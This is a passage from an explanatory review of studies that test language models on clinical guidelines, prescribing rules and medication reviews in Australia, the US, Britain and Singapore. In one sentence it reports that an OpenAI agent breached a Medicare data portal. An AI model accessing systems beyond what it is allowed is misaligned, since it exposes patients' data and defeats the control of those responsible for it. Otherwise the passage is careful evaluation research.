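Epstein also tried to trace the source of the wrong answers from the ten models he tested in July, but he could classify only 153 of 571. Of those 153, 66% followed an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22% followed another country's rule, and 12% matched no rule he could find. The other 418 could have a very different mix, so these percentages apply only to the answers he classified.

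Such errors could affect the care of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, for whom Australia has separate recommendations on some vaccines and treatments. Two questions were about these patients. The first was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for adults. All 28 models got it wrong, and 25 gave the previous Australian rule. The second was about the antibiotic dose for a child's ear infection, and eight models gave the dose from another country's guidance. When given the rules, all 28 models answered the vaccine question correctly and 27 got the dose right.

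The models did no worse on the 20 questions of this type than on comparable questions about other patients. Their errors seem to depend on whether a particular rule has changed or differs from the usual one.

All ten July models improved when they could search the web, scoring between 84% and 95%. They improved even on questions that Epstein had written so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign. He had expected search to make some of those answers worse. He did not repeat the experiment with newer models, and the scoring has changed since July, so these scores are not directly comparable with the others. Still, the improvement suggests that a model can often find the current rule without being given the passage, at least when the rule is on a public website.

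### An outdated answer key and a moving threshold

Epstein wrote every answer key, and no independent expert has reviewed them. One key has already turned out to be wrong. It concerned how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after acute rheumatic fever, an illness that can damage the heart. The key followed a 2017 review, which gave ten years or until age 21. Since 2020, Australian guidelines have set the minimum at five years or until age 21, whichever is longer.

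Under the old key, 19 of the 28 models lost the mark for giving the current answer, and eight gained it for giving the outdated one. An automatic check was meant to catch outdated keys by fetching each source again and confirming that it still contained the quoted sentence. The check failed, presumably because the 2017 article still contains the sentence. A hospital that checks its retrieval documents this way would miss the same problem.

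In the second condition, Epstein mistakenly gave all 28 models the outdated 2017 text as the governing rule. He excluded those answers when he corrected the key, which was reasonable for scoring. But they could have shown whether a model that knows the current rule abandons it when given an old one, and *AusClinBench* has no other test of this.

Before testing any models, Epstein had also decided that the leading model would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score was above 90%, and fail if the whole interval was below 90%. In July, the leading model failed. Epstein raised the threshold to 95% on 7 September, after he had seen the results for 25 models, because he considered one error in ten too many for rules that decide a subsidy or a vaccine.

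Changing a threshold after seeing the results is normally a serious problem, and Epstein had an interest in the outcome. He discloses that a failing verdict would continue the project and that his consultancy could sell advice on testing clinical AI. However, the change did not alter the verdict. Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, which gives an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result is undecided at either threshold. If the answer key were wrong on two of the questions Astra Pro was marked as getting right, the result would become a failure at 95%.

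The scores also don't measure how often the models would make errors in clinical practice. Epstein chose rules that are precise and easy to get wrong, and more than a third of the questions concern billing. He also tested the models without the software a vendor would build around them, which might look up the current PBS schedule before the model answers.

### A minimum standard for local rules

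Epstein proposes that regulators treat the model as an ingredient of a clinical product. Australia already limits some medicines to ingredients on a permitted list. Similarly, a vendor could use only models that meet a minimum accuracy on local rules and don't exceed a maximum rate of confident errors. The regulator would still evaluate the finished product.

The main argument for this is that buyers know very little about what these products contain. In Epstein's experience, practices rarely learn which model their software uses. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia, heard similar complaints when it consulted clinicians, consumers and industry. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that many users don't know a product contains AI,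 and that some developers expect healthcare providers to check its outputs while limiting access to information about how they trained or tested it. A public standard would give practices at least one independent figure.

However, Epstein's results are a strong argument against a standard that tests models on the question alone. Supplying the rule changed a model's score by up to 36 points, and every model then reached at least 90% on the paired questions. A strict test of unaided knowledge would probably have excluded the small model in the Oxford chatbot, which did well only because it had the hospital's guidelines. A product that combines an excellent model with last year's PBS schedule could pass the same test.

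Testing the finished product would avoid both mistakes. It would cost more, because a regulator would have to test every product rather than a few dozen models, but it would measure the answers clinicians see. The paired design would still help to show whether the model or the search had caused an error.

The TGA may not be the right body to set the standard. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation by a TGA official, lists reimbursement and clinical practice among the things the agency does not regulate, and 76 of the 142 questions are about PBS and Medicare billing rules. The TGA does regulate software that recommends treatments, so it could reasonably ask for evidence on the immunisation and urgent-care questions. But a transcription tool that suggests only billing codes would probably fall outside the TGA's powers.

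The proposal also conflicts with the TGA's general approach. The agency regulates a product according to its intended purpose, regardless of its technology, and its 2025 review recommended against special requirements for particular types of AI. It also wants Australian rules to match those of comparable countries, because most higher-risk devices arrive with overseas certification. Testing products on Australian subsidy rules would add a requirement for every foreign vendor. This may be justified, since overseas certification can't show that a product applies PBS rules correctly, but it would be a change of policy.

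A less ambitious version might fit the existing system. Manufacturers of medical devices must already hold evidence that their products are safe and perform as intended, and the TGA could ask them to include results from a test on local rules. The TGA is also consulting on plans that let manufacturers get future changes approved in advance, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash*. If these plans can cover a switch to a different model, they could require the new version to pass the same test before release.

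Australia announced plans for a separate AI safety regulator in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government's AI Safety Institute would independently assess models. The announced duties concern safety and security and do not appear to include testing models' knowledge of prescribing rules.

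Whichever body ran such a test would need independent experts to check the answer keys and would have to set the threshold before seeing any results. It would also need to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train models on them. Epstein has not published 112 of his questions, but he can't guarantee that they will stay out of future training, because he sent them to three Anthropic models through a service that gave him no control over data collection. The body running the test would have to repeat it regularly, because a product that passed in March could give out-of-date advice by June.

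## Adherence to national guidelines across countries

Some wrong answers in the Australian test followed an outdated rule or another country's rule, but the test was small and mostly covered subsidies and billing. Two much larger tests from 2026 measure how closely models follow clinical practice guidelines. One covers guidelines from many countries, and the other focuses on advice that has changed or that differs between regions.

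### Earlier tests

Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, how to treat breast, prostate and lung cancer. They compared its answers with the 2021 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. They wrote 104 prompts about 26 diagnoses, and three oncologists scored the answers, according to Healio's *Chatbot recommendations often differ from cancer treatment guidelines* (2023).

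ChatGPT gave at least one treatment that the guidelines supported in 98% of cases (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cancer treatment too nuanced for ChatGPT, Mass General Brigham finds*). However, about a third of its answers mixed correct and incorrect treatments, which makes the errors harder to spot (Brigham and Women's Hospital, *ChatGPT Shows Limited Ability to Recommend Guidelines-Based Cancer Treatments*, 2023). Healio gives the figure as 34.3% of recommendations, while the hospital counts answers. The hospital's unit is probably right, because 98% of 104 answers is 102, and 35 of 102 is 34.3%.

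A year later, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models on the records of real hospital patients with abdominal pain and found that the models did not reliably follow treatment guidelines. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

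Newer tests cover far more conditions and more countries, and some compare a model's answers with and without the guideline. They also use language models for most of the grading, because hundreds of thousands of answers are too many for a panel of oncologists to read.

### How CPGBench works

Tan and colleagues built their benchmark, CPGBench, from the 32,155 recommendations in their guideline collection. GPT-4o extracted each recommendation from its guideline, along with the patients it applies to and the recommended action. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, then wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient that advice. The conversations are in English, German or Chinese.

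DeepSeek-R1 also put a marker beside the sentence where the doctor applies the recommendation. Software checked that the marker was in one of the doctor's turns and that the patient had spoken just before. If either check failed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the conversation again.

Each conversation provides two tests. For detection, the software removes only the marker, and the tested model reads the whole conversation, lists the guideline recommendations it finds, and names the guideline each one comes from. For adherence, the software deletes the marked turn and everything after it, so the conversation ends with the patient speaking. The tested model then writes the doctor's next reply, and GPT-4o grades whether it contains the recommendation.

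For example, one guideline recommends testing adults with Down syndrome for type 2 diabetes every three years from the age of 30, even if they have no symptoms. In the detection test, the doctor has already proposed this screening and the model has to pick it out, while in the adherence test the model has to propose it. Under the grader's instructions, a reply that offers only routine blood tests and a physical examination should get no credit.

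Tan and colleagues tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. The last column covers 6,632 recommendations that a language model had classed as safety-critical, meaning that a mistake or delay could cause severe harm within hours or days:

| Model | Detected the recommendation | Named the right guideline | Followed the recommendation | Followed it, safety-critical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
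| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Tan and colleagues call the difference between detection and adherence a "know-do" gap, in which models know the guidelines but fail to apply them. However, the detection test is weak evidence of that knowledge, and much less useful than the adherence figures, because the advice is already in the conversation. A model can find it by reading carefully and isn't penalized for listing extra items. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, detected recommendations as often as GPT-5 but followed them about a third as often.

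Naming the guideline is a better test of knowledge, since the model was not given the title. Most models were best at naming guidelines from Britain, the United States and the World Health Organization. GPT-5 led for most sources but did worse than DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models on guidelines from mainland China, probably because the Chinese developers trained their models on more Chinese medical text.

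### What an adherence rate of 63% means

Most failures in this test are probably errors of omission, so GPT-5 did not necessarily give bad advice in the 37% of conversations it failed. It had only one reply to make the recommendation, and a model that sensibly asked another question or addressed a different problem first might get no credit.

The grader was also lenient. If a guideline advised against a treatment, a reply passed as long as it didn't propose that treatment. When a guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for advanced melanoma of the eye, GPT-4o passed a reply that mentioned only "immunotherapy", the broad class that includes it. Accepting a class in place of a specific drug would be a serious flaw in a formulary test, because a hospital approves specific drugs.

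To check GPT-4o's grading, clinicians and postgraduate medical students scored 600 of the replies as matching the recommendation, partly matching it or not matching it. When they scored a reply as a match or a non-match, GPT-4o usually agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This figure excludes the replies they scored as partial matches, about 44% of the total. GPT-4o had to pass or fail those replies, and it failed 57% of them.

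The human scores are less alarming than those in the table. Raters judged that fewer than one in five of the replies missed the recommendation completely, so many of the failures must be replies that gave part of the advice. The importance of the missing part depends on the case, and CPGBench does not grade the severity of omissions.

In a separate check of 1,500 conversations, clinicians rated 99.9% as at least partly reasonable lead-ins to the recommendation, but they found minor clinical flaws in more than half of the full conversations.

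CPGBench is less suited to finding outdated or foreign advice. New guidelines repeat much of what the old ones recommended, so a model can follow a recent guideline by repeating older advice. This is why GPT-4o followed some recommendations published after its release. The models also weren't told which country's guidance to use and had to infer it from the conversation. Testing for either problem requires cases where old and new advice, or two countries' advice, lead to different treatment.

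### When American and international advice conflict

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, built such cases from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians that summarises guidelines and evidence on one condition per article. Its US edition follows American guidelines, while its international edition also draws on British, European and other guidelines.

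For 82 conditions, a Gemini model compared the two editions and listed the differences that would affect care, such as a different first-choice drug or a different threshold for treatment. For each difference, it wrote an American and an international version of a patient description, each with its own answer key. This produced 731 pairs.

In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes but is otherwise at low risk of heart disease. QRISK3, a British calculator, puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 4.5%. The US edition recommends a cholesterol-lowering statin because American guidelines recommend one for adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. The international edition follows Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends routinely offering a statin only when the risk is at least 10%, so she wouldn't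 routinely be offered one.

Seven Gemini models, from 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.8 Flash, wrote treatment plans for these patients. The prompt specified which region applied. Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded the plans on a four-point scale, and only plans with the top grade counted as adherent. A plan could still get the top grade with an appropriate equivalent, such as another drug from the same class.

These are the average rates of adherence for the seven models. The first two rows follow from the averages and changes that Bergamaschi and colleagues report:

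| What the model received | US version | International version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient and the region | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Web search results as well | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| The matching edition instead | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

The models clearly followed American advice better than international advice. Web search narrowed this gap almost as much as the matching edition did, but it improved international adherence by only 4.2 points, compared with 18.9 for the matching edition. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how well search worked. With search, the models still got nearly four in ten international cases wrong.

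Each model wrote its search queries once and received a single batch of results, which could miss a recent revision or include American pages. In the Hokkaido hospital study, repeated searching helped a great deal with some questions, and it might help here too.

Some answers to the international cases also applied American thresholds while mentioning National Health Service pathways or Britain's emergency number, 999. A British doctor would probably notice an American drug name, but an American threshold in an otherwise British plan is much easier to miss.

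Even with the matching edition, almost a quarter of the international plans fell short of the guidelines. One reason is that each article covers many kinds of patient. On a separate set of 3,200 American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% unaided, 92.4% with the right article and 96.2% with only the relevant section. One of these patients had back pain with foot weakness, which calls for a prompt MRI scan. The model usually ordered the scan when given only the section, but with the whole article it usually delayed or declined the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain lasting less than six weeks. Hospitals could prevent some of these reasoning failures by giving the model shorter passages.

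### Revised and superseded guidance

To study changes over time, Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the December 2025 and September 2026 US editions. The publisher had revised 283 articles, but only 140 of them in ways that affected care. Those changes produced 630 cases.

One patient is a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The old American guideline recommended drugs for such patients starting at a risk of 10%, so he would have received only advice on diet and exercise. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5% and introduced a new risk calculator, so he should now get a drug as well.

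Without help, the models followed the revised advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points, while giving the models the revised article instead raised it by 15.0 points, to about 86%.

When the researchers supplied the superseded article instead, every model did worse than it had with no article. The wrong region's edition had the same effect on both American and international cases. Some models must have changed a correct answer because the supplied text contradicted it.

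Adding retrieval to a model may make its advice worse if a hospital's document collection still contains an old protocol. Retrieval only works because models follow the text they receive, so they also follow outdated protocols. The safest remedy is to remove old versions from the collection.

The exact percentages are not reliable, partly because Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. The grader agreed with physicians on 89% of 200 plans for a general set of cases, but the researchers had used those same plans to tune it. Nobody separately checked its grades on the regional or revised cases. Physicians rated only one of the 200 plans as a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose, so the check can't show how well the grader detects dangerous advice. On the 3,200 American cases, the grader put the rate of major deviations below 1% in every condition, but people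 still need to confirm that figure.

The regional cases also deliberately cover only points on which the editions disagree, so the 58.1% score does not show how often the model would err on ordinary questions. The researchers tested none of Google's largest models. Both editions mainly reflect medicine in rich countries, so the test cannot show how models would perform in a country with fewer laboratories and a much shorter list of medicines.

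### Are guidelines the right standard?

Both tests grade answers against published recommendations. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) objects to this practice because guidelines only summarize what experts believed when they wrote them. It argues that developers should train and test medical AI on what happened to real patients after treatment.

Part of their argument is that guidelines are generic. Guidelines have to be readable and usable, so they can't cover every combination of illnesses, medicines and personal circumstances. They also take years to write, and doctors have to deal with new evidence in the meantime. They aren't legally binding either. In the United States, following a guideline may help a doctor defend against a malpractice claim, but departing from one isn't malpractice in itself.

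Kaul and Khurshid use a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet to illustrate the problem. Diltiazem, one of her heart drugs, was causing the swelling. She was taking furosemide to remove the fluid and a potassium supplement because the furosemide lowered her potassium. She also had trouble taking all her pills. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified the rest of her treatment. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians that cites medical literature, produced a plan that increased the furosemide and added more drugs, and described it as "guideline-directed". Two versions of ChatGPT for healthcare workers also did not identify that one drug was causing the need for another.

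This is a single case, chosen by critics to make their point, but doctors' own behaviour also suggests that perfect adherence is the wrong target. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which care matched guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Ignorance or outdated training surely explains some of the shortfall, but Kaul and Khurshid also cite a study in which doctors seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, whom they presumably wanted to treat well.

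Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 cases. Only 50.5% of the plans were adherent, but the grader rated just 2% as major deviations. Most of the other non-adherent plans left something out, and more than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care that these doctors don't normally provide. Doctors also write short notes and spread tests over several visits, while a model can easily list every possible test, so a higher score for a model could partly reflect a longer list.

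These are good reasons not to demand 100% adherence, but they don't excuse a model that departs from a guideline by mistake. A departure is justified when the clinician knows the rule and has a reason to think it doesn't suit the patient. For example, a British doctor might prescribe a statin to the 46-year-old woman with diabetes because her father and brother both had heart attacks in their forties. The doctor knows that her calculated risk is below the British threshold, can explain the decision to her, and can record the reason for the next doctor. A model might recommend the same statin because it has applied the American rule, without anyone having decided that this patient should be an exception.

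Most of the regional errors were probably of this unnoticed kind. Each case was written so that the local recommendation would apply, and international adherence rose by 18.9 points when the models received the right edition. The patients were the same, so any good reason for an exception would still have applied. Some of the rise may only show that the models follow whichever edition they receive, since they followed the wrong ones too. But a response that departed from the local rule for a reason should at least have mentioned the rule.

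Models can also follow guidelines unthinkingly. OpenEvidence's plan for the 87-year-old woman fitted the guidelines but missed the cause of her swelling, and a decision-support tool in Kenyan clinics gave some potentially harmful advice that agreed with guidelines. A better test would ask the model to state the recommendation that applies, its source, and any reason for departing from it. Graders could then mark the recommendation and its source separately from the reason. Neither CPGBench nor the Google study does this. GPT-5 has difficulty naming guidelines, which suggests that current models would score low on the recommendation and its source.

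Until models follow national guidelines reliably, clinicians have to notice when they don't. In the Google study, physicians wrote their own plans, then saw an AI plan and could revise theirs. For a woman with signs of an underactive thyroid, the AI recommended starting hormone tablets before a blood test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician rejected that recommendation but adopted a useful blood test from the same plan. Overall, adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, although the study had no comparison group that took a second look without AI.

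The physician could reject the tablets because they knew the rule. The physicians left their plans unchanged 7.5% of the time on specialist cases, compared with 22.1% on ordinary primary care cases. The AI helped them most on specialist cases, where adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%, but they would also be least likely to recognise an outdated or foreign rule in those cases.

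## Medication reviews on NHS patient records

Both large tests of national guidelines used fictional patients written by language models. Real patients' records are longer, and the important facts are harder to find in them. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on records from Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

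The model's task was a medication review, in which a doctor or pharmacist normally goes through everything a patient takes and changes whatever is unsafe or unnecessary. The NHS doesn't have enough staff to meet its targets for these reviews, so software that did part of the work could be very useful.

### The records and the reviewer

The researchers had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The records listed diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays as codes, without the doctors' free-text notes. Software turned each patient's record into one long document in date order. The model, gpt-oss-120b, is a larger version of the one in the Oxford chatbot. It read the document, listed any problems, gave the evidence for each, and proposed what to do. It had no guidelines or drug reference to consult.

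From a test set of 200,000 patients, the researchers chose 300 in three groups:

- 100 had met at least one prescribing safety indicator, a fixed rule for spotting risky prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma.
- 100 had met no indicator but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their GP.
- 100 came from the other patients who had met no indicator. The system had flagged 50 of them as needing a change and passed the other 50.

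After the researchers dropped 23 patients with poor data, 277 remained. This sample has far more complicated patients than an ordinary GP's list.

One clinician with expertise in medication safety judged the system's answers for all 277. The researchers had hoped to use past reviews in the records as an answer key, but the codes were useless for this because patients' medicines changed within three months about as often whether the review had recorded a problem (30.8%) or not (30.2%).

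### From a flag to the right action

Normand and colleagues scored the system on three questions. A patient counted towards the third question only if the system had got every problem right on the second.

| Question | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a problem? | 206 with a problem | Flagged all 206 |
| Is there a problem? | 71 without one | Left 59 alone, flagged 12 |
| Which problems? | 206 with a problem | All correct for 121, some correct for 85 |
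| What should the doctor do? | 121 with all problems correct | Right for 71, partly right for 46, wrong for 4 |

The system flagged every patient who had a problem (100% sensitivity) and did not flag 83.1% of those who had none (83.1% specificity). But its whole answer was right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), and 59 of those 130 needed no change. Among the 206 patients who did need a change, its whole answer was right for 71, about a third.

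A system can have perfect sensitivity and still give poor advice, because sensitivity measures only whether it flags the patients who have a problem. Suppose a man takes two drugs that interact badly and a third at too high a dose. A system that notices only the interaction, and then tells him to stop the wrong drug, has still flagged him correctly. Flagging is also fairly easy with patients like these, since someone on fifteen medicines will often have something worth changing.

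The system was partly correct for 85 patients. For 57 of them, its list mixed real problems with ones the clinician rejected. For the other 28, every problem it listed was real, but the list was incomplete.

The system also flagged 46% of a larger sample of patients who had met no indicator. At that rate it would flag nearly a million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags checked in this group, so most of them may be justified, but a service that already misses its review targets could not act on them all.

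### Five kinds of failure

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Stopping a woman's contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old woman who had come off them nine months earlier |
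| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Urgently starting insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes, who must already have been getting it from a hospital |
| Factual error | 25 | Describing a brand of angina tablet as an opioid |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping the antidepressant amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it over several weeks |

Normand and colleagues conclude that the main problem is context. Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual, and the other 153 came from applying medical knowledge badly to a particular patient. If they are right, retrieval would fix few of these failures, although it fixed most failures in the Oxford and Australian tests. One reason for the difference could be that each Australian question depended on a single rule, whereas a medication review can involve dozens of conflicting rules.

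However, the 153 include some failures that look like missing knowledge. The system told one woman to replace her two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist. It also failed to suggest folic acid for some patients on methotrexate. A drug reference would have supplied both facts, as well as the advice to reduce amitriptyline slowly. The researchers never gave the model the relevant rules, so their test, unlike the Australian one, could not separate recall failures from reasoning failures.

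The prompt did include one useful rule, that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a tablet to reach a dose no single tablet provides. A 56-year-old woman was taking ramipril this way, combining a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet to make 3.75 mg. Despite the rule, the system called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet.

The system also mishandled a local supply problem. A 95-year-old man's record listed two similar blood pressure drugs, ramipril and quinapril. According to a short note on the prescription, he was getting ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock. The system still warned that he was taking both and could suffer low blood pressure and kidney damage.

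### A painkiller gel and a heart drug

An 82-year-old woman with moderate kidney disease was using an ibuprofen gel for muscle pain. She also took furosemide, which removes fluid, and candesartan, a blood pressure drug. Ibuprofen tablets can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and the danger is greater for someone taking both of these drugs. The system assumed the gel carried the same risk and recommended stopping it immediately. But the skin absorbs so little ibuprofen from a gel that the reviewer saw no reason to expect kidney damage.

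The advice would have deprived her of a useful treatment for no benefit. If she had then bought ibuprofen tablets for the pain, the advice could have created the risk it was meant to remove. The system made a similar mistake with a patient who had a stomach ulcer, used the gel and took naproxen tablets. It flagged both painkillers but did not identify the tablets as the real danger.

In one case, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had recently started verapamil. The drug slows the heart but can also weaken its pumping, so doctors generally avoid it in heart failure. The system correctly identified the conflict, but its recommendation to stop verapamil at once was dangerous.

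A grader that checked only for forbidden drug combinations would have passed this answer. But her doctor had probably prescribed verapamil to control her heart rate. If she stopped it without a replacement, her heart could start racing, which is especially dangerous for someone with heart failure. The reviewer wanted the doctor to find out why she was taking it, consider a safer alternative and talk to a specialist.

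This was the only failure that a clinician rated as potentially severe. The ratings assumed that somebody followed the advice without checking it, in which case 48.3% of failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm, and none would have been likely to cause death. These percentages fit a total of 147, the number of patients without a fully correct answer, but not the 178 failures. If 147 is the right total, the advice would have caused moderate or severe harm to 12 of the 277 patients, or about 4%.

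### How far to trust the results

Some of the overconfidence probably came from the prompt. The researchers didn't want the model to tell everyone to seek medical advice, so the prompt required specific actions, such as stopping a named drug, and allowed a referral to a specialist only if the answer also said what needed to happen. The model also had no way to ask for more information. In 42 of the 51 failures in this group, it acted before gathering information, so a system that could ask questions might do much better.

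A bigger concern is that the reviewing clinician saw the system's answer while judging each patient. To measure the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the system ten times per patient. It repeated its original answer 96.4% of the time for patients it had flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had passed. They calculated that a system this inconsistent should agree with the clinician about whether there was a problem for about 88% of patients. The actual figure was 95.7%, so the clinician was probably swayed by the system's answers, and the 100% sensitivity is likely too high.

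Only one reviewer judged the system's output, and one of the published failures looks like the reviewer's mistake. The system recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease. The reviewer rejected this because her ten-year risk score was 7.8%, below the British threshold of 10%. But that threshold is for people who do not yet have heart disease, and British guidance recommends statins for those who do, whatever their score. Unless the diagnosis in her record was wrong, the system was right to recommend one.

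The advice still does not look good enough to use unchecked. A reviewer who was inclined to favour the system's answers found fault with more than half of them. The system also did worse on more complicated patients, who most need a review. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking fifteen or more.

The researchers could not run the largest models inside the secure system that held the records, and the best current models would probably do better than gpt-oss-120b. The three smaller models they tried did worse, including MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text. But that comparison favours gpt-oss-120b, because the answer key came from a clinician's comments on gpt-oss-120b's answers.

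### Single prescriptions in an American hospital

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower task. It used MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, to create 1,547 multiple-choice questions about 584 patients. Each question is set at a point when a doctor was about to prescribe. The model is given the patient's medical history, allergies and usual medicines, followed by a timeline of test results, scans, procedures and earlier prescriptions. It must then pick every drug the doctor ordered at that point, with the dose and route, from a list that also contains five wrong options.

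A language model creates plausible wrong options. It first writes out, step by step, why the real prescription suited the patient. It then ignores or changes one or more facts in that reasoning and chooses a drug that would suit the altered patient. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, for example, ignoring the allergy leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common treatment that contains a penicillin. A model being tested can easily choose it if it overlooks the allergy in the record. Nitrofurantoin would be too easy to rule out because it doesn't treat pneumonia.

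A physician checked 95 of the wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable. The check covered only 19 of the prescribing moments, but it suggests that most of the wrong options really are wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest exact-match rate of the 16 models, picking all the right options and none of the wrong ones 46.1% of the time. It scored almost as high as the leader on *MedQA*. F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 45.2 to 77.1 out of 100 across the models. Extra training on medical text added at most 2.2 points.

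The exact-match figure makes performance look worse than it is, because one wrong option fails the whole answer. On a question with three right options and five wrong ones, a model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time will get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). An answer that leaves out a minor drug also scores the same as one that includes a drug the patient is allergic to.

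Chen and colleagues describe two common kinds of error. In one, the model overlooks something the record plainly states, such as an allergy. In the other, it has the facts but fails to draw the clinical conclusion. Scores also fell for prescriptions late in a hospital stay, when the timeline was longer. The NHS study found a similar decline with complicated patients.

The answer key treats the doctor's actual prescription as correct, even though doctors make mistakes. Like *MedQA*, the test can't show whether a model would propose an off-formulary drug.

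### Intensive care regimens from 2023

An older study, *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), let models write whole treatment plans. In autumn 2023, it gave four models one worked example and seven invented intensive care cases, and asked each model for an updated list of medicines. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every list without knowing which model had written it.

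| Model | Reviews that reported a life-threatening recommendation (of 49) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 28 | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 38.8% |
| Llama 2 | 14 | 28.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 16.3% |

Chase and colleagues present these figures as shares of regimens, but each model wrote only seven. Seven pharmacists each reviewed all of them, which gives 49 reviews per model. The pharmacists often disagreed. The eight reports of a life-threatening recommendation by GPT-4 concerned three regimens, and the other 13 of the 21 reviews of those regimens reported none.

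Some of the advice was dangerous. One model recommended 250 mL of very concentrated salt solution for a patient with high pressure inside the skull, when the usual dose is 30 mL. All four models were obsolete by the time the study appeared in November 2025, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Pharmacists working with a model

A hospital could instead use a model to help a pharmacist check prescriptions that doctors have already written. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this in Singapore. They wrote 40 complex cases containing 91 prescribing errors, adapted from real reports at their hospital. A panel of experienced pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

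Six pharmacists took part, four of whom had five years' experience or less. Each reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a different seven or eight with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In a crossover study like this, half the participants normally start with the tool and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Here, the researchers assigned the order at random and left at least a day between the two rounds.

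A response counted as catching an error only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable remedy and posed no significant risk to the patient. Pharmacists caught 46% of errors without the model and 61% with it. With the model, they caught 66% of serious errors, about one and a half times their rate without it. The model alone caught 52% of these.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The overall differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and six pharmacists are too few to represent the profession. The result for serious errors is based on only 29 of them.

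Even so, a model is probably safer in this role than when it recommends treatment itself, because the pharmacist can still find errors it misses in an existing prescription and ignore its false alarms. A model that recommends treatment can introduce a dangerous drug that nobody had planned to give, as in the intensive care study. Only about 35% of the problems that Claude raised on its own were real, but when pharmacists used its output, 57% of the problems they reported were real, slightly more than the 52% without it.

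The NHS system might also be more useful in this role. It was much better at finding patients with a problem than at deciding what to do, and a pharmacist could make that decision. For the woman on verapamil, a warning about her heart failure would have helped if a pharmacist had then asked why she was taking the drug.

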